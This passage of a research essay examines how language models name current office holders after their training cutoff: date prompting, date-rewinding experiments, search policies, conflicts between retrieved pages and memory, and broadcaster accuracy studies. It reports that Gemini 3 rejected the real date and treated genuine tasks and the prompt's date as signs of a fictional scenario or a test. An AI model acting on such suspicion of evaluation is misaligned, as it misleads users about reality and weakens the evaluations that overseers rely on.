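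The US presidency would allow a sharper test on a current model. Researchers could take a model with a cutoff in mid-2024, state a series of dates from late 2024 to early 2025, and record the probability of "Biden" for each. If the model uses the rules about presidential terms, the probability should drop suddenly after 20 January. If it only treats old information as less reliable, the probability should decline gradually, and if it ignores the date, the probability should not change. The prompt would need to omit any instruction like Anthropic's about current officeholders, which tells the model to give a warning whatever the date.

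### Asking for an answer as of an earlier date

It should be easier to move a model's current date backwards than forwards, because the model has already learned the names it needs. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested moving the date backwards as a way to check forecasts. If a model could answer as though it had not read about an event, researchers could test its predictions on past events instead of waiting for new ones.

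The researchers told each model to behave as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date, then asked three kinds of question. Of these, 675 were about facts that have changed, such as who the US president is. With a 2022 cutoff, the right answer is Biden. Another 303 asked about words whose meaning has changed. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The remaining 689 concerned indirect consequences. With a 2018 cutoff, a model asked when the Tokyo Olympics took place should say 2020, as planned, because it should ignore the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

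GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B succeeded on an average of 82.5% of the changed facts and 70.0% of the words, but only 19.2% of the indirect consequences. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did much better on the indirect consequences. The table gives the success rates for two wordings of the instruction:

| Model | Changed facts | Changed meanings | Indirect consequences |
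|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 57–58% | 13–15% |
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 69–75% | 14–20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84–85% | 67% | 70–72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89–90% | 57–62% | 48–53% |

The figures for changed facts support the view that stating the date alone can get a model to choose among the office holders it knows. But the task was easier than in a normal conversation, because each question came with both the older and the newer answer, and the model only had to switch between them. Many of the facts also aren't about offices. The figures for changed meanings are even weaker evidence, because an answer counted as a success if it was at all closer to the old meaning than the model's original answer, and a random change of wording would often meet that standard.

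The third kind of question affects the turnover calculation. Suppose researchers tell a model trained on data from 2026 to answer as if it were mid-2024, then ask who will be chancellor two years later. A good forecast would weigh Scholz's chances against his rivals'. A model that cannot ignore its later training data will tend to say "Merz", which will look like an excellent prediction. A fair test of whether models predict turnover therefore has to ask about dates after their real training cutoff.

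Gao and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because some of the training text has no dates and because the models' instruction tuning probably did not include instructions to assume an earlier cutoff. More elaborate prompts help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that prompting a model to recall relevant knowledge before answering worked better than asking directly or asking for step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gain on questions about indirect consequences.

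### When a model rejects the stated date

Stating the date doesn't help if the model treats it as false. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, as Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported. When he told it that the year was 2025, it rejected the date and accused him of trickery. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

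Some caution about a user's claims is reasonable, since users can be mistaken or lying. Anthropic instructs Claude in its prompts neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after its cutoff that it can't check. Gemini mistakenly treated the date as evidence of a trick, even though a model is always used after its training data ends.

The problem continued after the release. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the author asked the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, and the summary of the model's reasoning called the task "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported the same behaviour on a question about an office, "Who leads the Department of War?" The model ran a search that returned mentions of a second Trump term and JD Vance as vice president, and its reasoning described these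 results as looking like an alternate reality or satire. It still gave the right answer, Pete Hegseth. In another conversation, its reasoning treated the date in the prompt as a further sign that it was being tested.

A model can therefore reject the date it is given and still name the current office holder. In the author's experience, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending much of its reasoning on whether the present was real. An outdated name is more likely when the model has no search results to copy from, because it may then name whoever held the office at its training cutoff.

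The training data may explain this. All of it dates from before the cutoff, so any passage that describes a later date as the present must be fiction, a forecast or an error. A model that has learned this pattern will apply it even to a true statement of today's date. If so, developers could correct this by training on examples in which the prompt gives a date after the cutoff and the right response is to accept it. Van Adrichem and colleagues' tuning is a limited precedent. Their examples all gave the year as 2023 in the system prompt, yet the model learned to repeat whatever year the prompt stated, even 2223.

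## Looking up the current holder

Stating the date cannot give a model the name of someone who took office unexpectedly after its training cutoff, but a web page can. To answer a question about an office, an assistant with a search tool has to do six things:

1. Recognise that the answer may have changed since its cutoff.
2. Write a query and send it to a search engine.
3. Choose which results to read.
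4. Work out what each page reports and for what date.
5. Settle any disagreement among the pages, or between the pages and its memory.
6. Give the name with the date of the evidence.

An outdated name can get through at any of these steps.

### Deciding whether to search

"Who is the German chancellor?" is easy to recognize as a question about the present. It is harder to see that "Draft a letter to the German chancellor about late trains" also depends on the date, because the user hasn't asked who holds the office, though the letter needs a name. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) warns that models with search tools may miss questions that depend on the date only implicitly. In the paper's medical example, Llama 3.1 was asked indirectly whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed attention. It relied on older US standards, overlooked a stricter European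 limit from February 2024, and gave no indication that the rules might have changed.

Searching only when the model is unsure misses more than half of the answers that name an earlier holder, as the entropy results showed. Asking the model several times doesn't help much either. Elbadry and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat the same outdated name in every sample, so a method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will accept it.

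Another policy is to search whenever the model would otherwise admit that it doesn't know. How well this works depends on the model. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. For events after the last cutoff that the test detected, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, Grok-4 77% and gpt-oss-120b only 32%. The rates are probably lower for questions about offices, because a model has an old answer to give when asked who the chancellor is, but not when asked who died in a recent shooting.

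Elbadry and colleagues suggest searching when their probe indicates that an office has changed hands. They say this gives comparable accuracy with less retrieval, and cite their section on detection as evidence. But neither that section nor the appendix contains a retrieval experiment, so no published figure supports the claim.

A rough calculation shows what the saving might be. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about offices, of which 200 have changed hands since the cutoff. The probe's average AUROC was 0.89. If its scores follow two normal distributions with the same spread, one for changed and one for unchanged offices, the results are:

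| Policy | Searches | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 200 |
| Search when the probe's score is high, set to catch 80% of changes | about 310 | 40 |
| Search when the probe's score is high, set to catch 95% of changes | about 560 | 10 |
| Always search | 1,000 | 0 |

The probe could avoid a little under half of the searches if the developer accepted missing one change in twenty. Only someone who can read the model's activations could use it, and it needs training on labelled examples for each model. If it mostly detects the type of office and the year, as it probably does, a classifier given only the question might avoid as many searches.

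The simplest policy is to search for every question about a current holder. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a search, *c*, and the cost of an outdated name, *L*. With the constant-turnover formula, searching pays when

(1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)) × *L* > *c*

where *t* is the time since the cutoff and *m* the mean tenure. For the German chancellorship, the chance of a change after 18 months is about 16%, so a search pays if a wrong name costs more than about six times as much as the search. Most people who send a letter to the wrong chancellor would probably put the cost higher than that.

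Anthropic seems to have chosen this policy for chats in which Claude can search. Anthropic explains that its published prompts, which include a general warning about current officeholders, apply to some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on. Leaked System Prompts' *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), an unofficial copy from April, contains a much stricter instruction to search before giving any factual answer about the present-day world, with "who holds a role" as an example. It also includes the sentence "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search."

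Anthropic has not confirmed the copy, but other evidence suggests that such instructions exist. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison reports that he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its prompt and received the answer that the software adds separate blocks for enabled features, including guidelines for web search. A model's account of its own prompt is not conclusive either. If the leaked wording is accurate, it avoids the weakness of a confidence-based policy, because a model can be very confident that someone who left office last year is still chancellor.

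### Finding and reading the pages

A model that searches can still write a bad query. If a user asks what the German chancellor has announced about pensions this week, a model with a mid-2024 cutoff might search for "Olaf Scholz pensions" and get pages about Scholz. Its outdated memory would then shape the results that were supposed to correct it. Searching by title, as in "German chancellor pensions", avoids this problem.

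The user's instructions can also misdirect a search. The questions in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material. When the broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was, ChatGPT cited, among other pages, the Wikipedia article about Yle, which contains nothing about the pope. The request probably shifted the search from the question to the broadcaster.

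The web has the same imbalance as a model's training data. In the sentence-counting example, about 94% of the sentences named a long-serving predecessor. If a search engine picked five pages at random from a collection with those proportions, all five would name the predecessor 72% of the time:

0.9375⁵ ≈ 0.72

Real search engines do much better because they favour recent pages for many news queries. But an old page that many other sites link to can still rank above a new one.

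Tu Vu and colleagues' *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced an early remedy, which was to list dated search results in the prompt from oldest to newest, with the newest closest to where the model began its answer. *HoH*, a 2025 benchmark of outdated information in retrieval, showed that outdated results reduced accuracy even when the current information was also in the prompt.

Even a relevant page can mislead a model that reads it without its date. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu in 2025, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006, when the present tense was correct. Similarly, a model that reads "Chancellor Scholz is in Paris today" without the article's date could name Scholz as chancellor after he has left office.

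Other answers in the study relied on old material for questions about the present. Copilot answered the Italian broadcaster Rai's question "What does NATO do?" using a video from 2022 and an article from 2014. Mark Rutte became secretary general only in 2024, so neither source could have named him as the incumbent. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although Portugal had voted again the month before.

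### When memory and the page disagree

A search may find a page that names Merz when the model learned Scholz in training. Early research suggested that the model would often still answer Scholz. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name, and models asked about the passage often gave the name they had learned in training.

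By 2024, models often made the opposite mistake of trusting incorrect retrieved text over their own correct answers. *ClashEval* tested six leading models, including GPT-4o, on retrieved text with deliberate errors. When their own answer was correct, the models still adopted the error more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the error was implausible or when they were more confident in their own answer.

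A model should follow a retrieved page about an office holder only if the page is newer than what the model learned in training. Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge runs to the end of May 2026, according to its published prompt, so it should be able to name Merz as chancellor without searching. If it retrieves a page from 2024 and follows it, it will replace a correct name with an outdated one. Keeping confident answers when a page contradicts them offers limited protection, because a model that does this would reject the 2024 page but also a correct report of a handover after its cutoff.

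A better rule is to compare the page's date with the model's cutoff, but models often give the wrong cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021. OpenAI gives a date in mid-2024, and the model's accuracy on news events dropped sharply after September 2023. Grok-4's answer was a year too early. A model that places its cutoff too early will search more often than it needs to, which is mostly harmless. But it may also treat a page from 2022 as newer than its training data, and so drop a correct name.

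The broadcasters found answers that seem to contain information from both sources. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis, then added, "He died on April 21, 2025". It cited Dutch Wikipedia's article on Francis for both statements. An article that gives the date of his death is unlikely to call him the current pope, so the first statement probably came from the model's weights or an older copy of the page. Meta AI's reply about Biden and Trump in January 2025 had the same form.

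In another case, Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility when Radio France questioned it in 2025. Gemini made this error even though, as the EBU's study notes, the White House page it cited had the correct information.

### Three pages and two chancellors

Take a user who asks on 5 December 2026 who the German chancellor is. Suppose the search returns these pages:

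| Page | Published | Text | Date the text is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a biography | 3 March 2025 | "Olaf Scholz has been chancellor since 8 December 2021." | 3 March 2025 |
| B, a news report | 7 May 2025 | "Friedrich Merz took office as chancellor yesterday." | 6 May 2025 |
| C, a feature on the energy crisis | 20 November 2026 | "In September 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a relief package." | September 2022 |

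A majority vote gives Scholz, by two pages to one. So does choosing the most recent page, page C, which came out two weeks before the question. All three pages are accurate, so checking each source's reliability doesn't help.

Page A's publication date is useful because "has been chancellor since" describes the situation when the page was published, on 3 March 2025. But page C describes the past, so its publication date doesn't show who is chancellor now. The assistant has to work out which period each sentence describes before it orders the evidence. Sorting the results by publication date, as *FreshLLMs* did, would put page C in the most prominent position.

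The tenure dates settle the matter. Page A gives 8 December 2021 as the start of Scholz's tenure, and page B gives 6 May 2025 as the start of Merz's. The chancellorship has only one holder at a time, so Merz's first day must have ended Scholz's tenure, even though none of the pages reports when Scholz left. Page C fits too, since September 2022 falls within Scholz's tenure. The rule is to choose

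the person *i* with the latest start *i* such that start *i* ≤ today

provided that no page reports that this person has left. The condition "≤ today" excludes a successor who has won an election but not yet taken office. In December 2024, for example, many new articles named Trump as the next US president, but Biden was still the incumbent. The proviso covers vacancies. On 22 April 2025, Francis's tenure was still the latest to have begun, but nobody was pope.

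One doubt remains. The newest page that supports Merz is 19 months old, and someone could have replaced him since. With a mean tenure of 8.6 years, the chance that he is still chancellor is

e^(−1.58/8.6) ≈ 83%

A second search can deal with this. In its April 2026 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to search again when the first results are off target, though here they are relevant but too old. Finding Euronews' report of 4 December 2026 about the chancellor's hand operation would reduce the gap from 19 months to one day, and the chance of an unnoticed handover to about 0.03%.

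The assistant could then answer "Friedrich Merz, according to a report from 4 December 2026". The date shows a reader in 2028 how old the evidence is. If the assistant had stopped after the first search, it should have written "Friedrich Merz took office on 6 May 2025, and I found no later change". This answer is weaker, but the user can judge how much to rely on it.

### How well assistants do it

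The broadcasters' study is still the largest test of assistants on news questions. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters collected 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions from the free versions of four assistants, and journalists rated them. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem, at 31%, was poor sourcing, such as missing sources or sources that don't support what the assistant wrote. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, with rates between 18% and 22% for each assistant. The rates were higher for DW's questions, at 53% for problems of any kind and 29% for accuracy.

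None of these figures measures how often the answers named outdated office holders. The accuracy figure also includes altered quotations, wrong numbers and errors about the law. But the report describes outdated information as one of the most common problems. Besides Scholz, Stoltenberg and Francis, its examples include Paul Van Tigchelt, whom Gemini called Belgium's justice minister after he had left the post.

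Assistants in the study also rarely declined to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 shared and local questions (0.5%). The report connects this to a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard found that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had started searching the web. Search gives an assistant something to say about almost any question, so when a lookup fails, the assistant may give an old name where an earlier model would have given a disclaimer.

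In the BBC's part of the 2025 study, 25% of answers had significant accuracy problems, down from 31% in an earlier test from December 2024. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests used different questions and versions of the assistants. The 2025 study tested ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which are far behind the best models of late 2026.

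There is less evidence about newer assistants. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change. The examples in the report's summary are policies and figures, not office holders.

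Asking the same question every day is a good way to find the failures described here. An assistant that searches on Monday but answers from memory on Sunday may give two different names for the same office, and a test that asks once will record only one of them. A daily question about the British prime minister would be a useful addition, because Full Fact's report names Andy Burnham as prime minister, whereas a model with a 2025 cutoff would name Keir Starmer from memory.

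Nobody seems to have published figures on how often the assistants of late 2026 name outdated office holders. The America.gov chatbot made this mistake in September, so such errors still happen.

### Copying a name and following a succession

An assistant that finds "Chancellor Friedrich Merz" on a page can copy the name, just as it can from an announcement in the prompt. It can therefore answer correctly without representing the office as a role.

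Lookup can also partly substitute for a role representation. If the company assistant that pays invoices has to check the staff directory before every payment, it will write to Jonas Keller from 1 March, whether or not it has learned that the power to approve payments passes to a new director. But the directory lists only the current director, so it doesn't help the assistant judge Anna Weber's approval of 25 February.

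The three-page example also requires more than copying, because to choose Merz the assistant has to treat the later appointment as the end of the earlier tenure. This takes some grasp of succession, but it may be shallow, since a model could follow the rule "take the name with the latest start date" without having learned that a new chancellor replaces the old one.

Researchers could use posts that several people hold at once to test whether a model has learned how each post works or just picks the latest name. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, has sixteen judges. If one page reports that a judge joined in 2023 and another that a different judge joined in 2025, the later appointment doesn't show that the earlier judge has left. Researchers could give a model matching pairs of pages about chancellors and judges, with invented names so that it can't rely on memory, and ask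 who is in office now. A model that always picks the latest name would leave out the first judge, while one that has learned how each post works should name one chancellor but both judges.

If a third set of pages reported that the chancellor had died and nobody had taken over, the right answer would be that the office is vacant. Copilot failed a simpler version of this test when it gave the date of Pope Francis's death and still called him the current pope.
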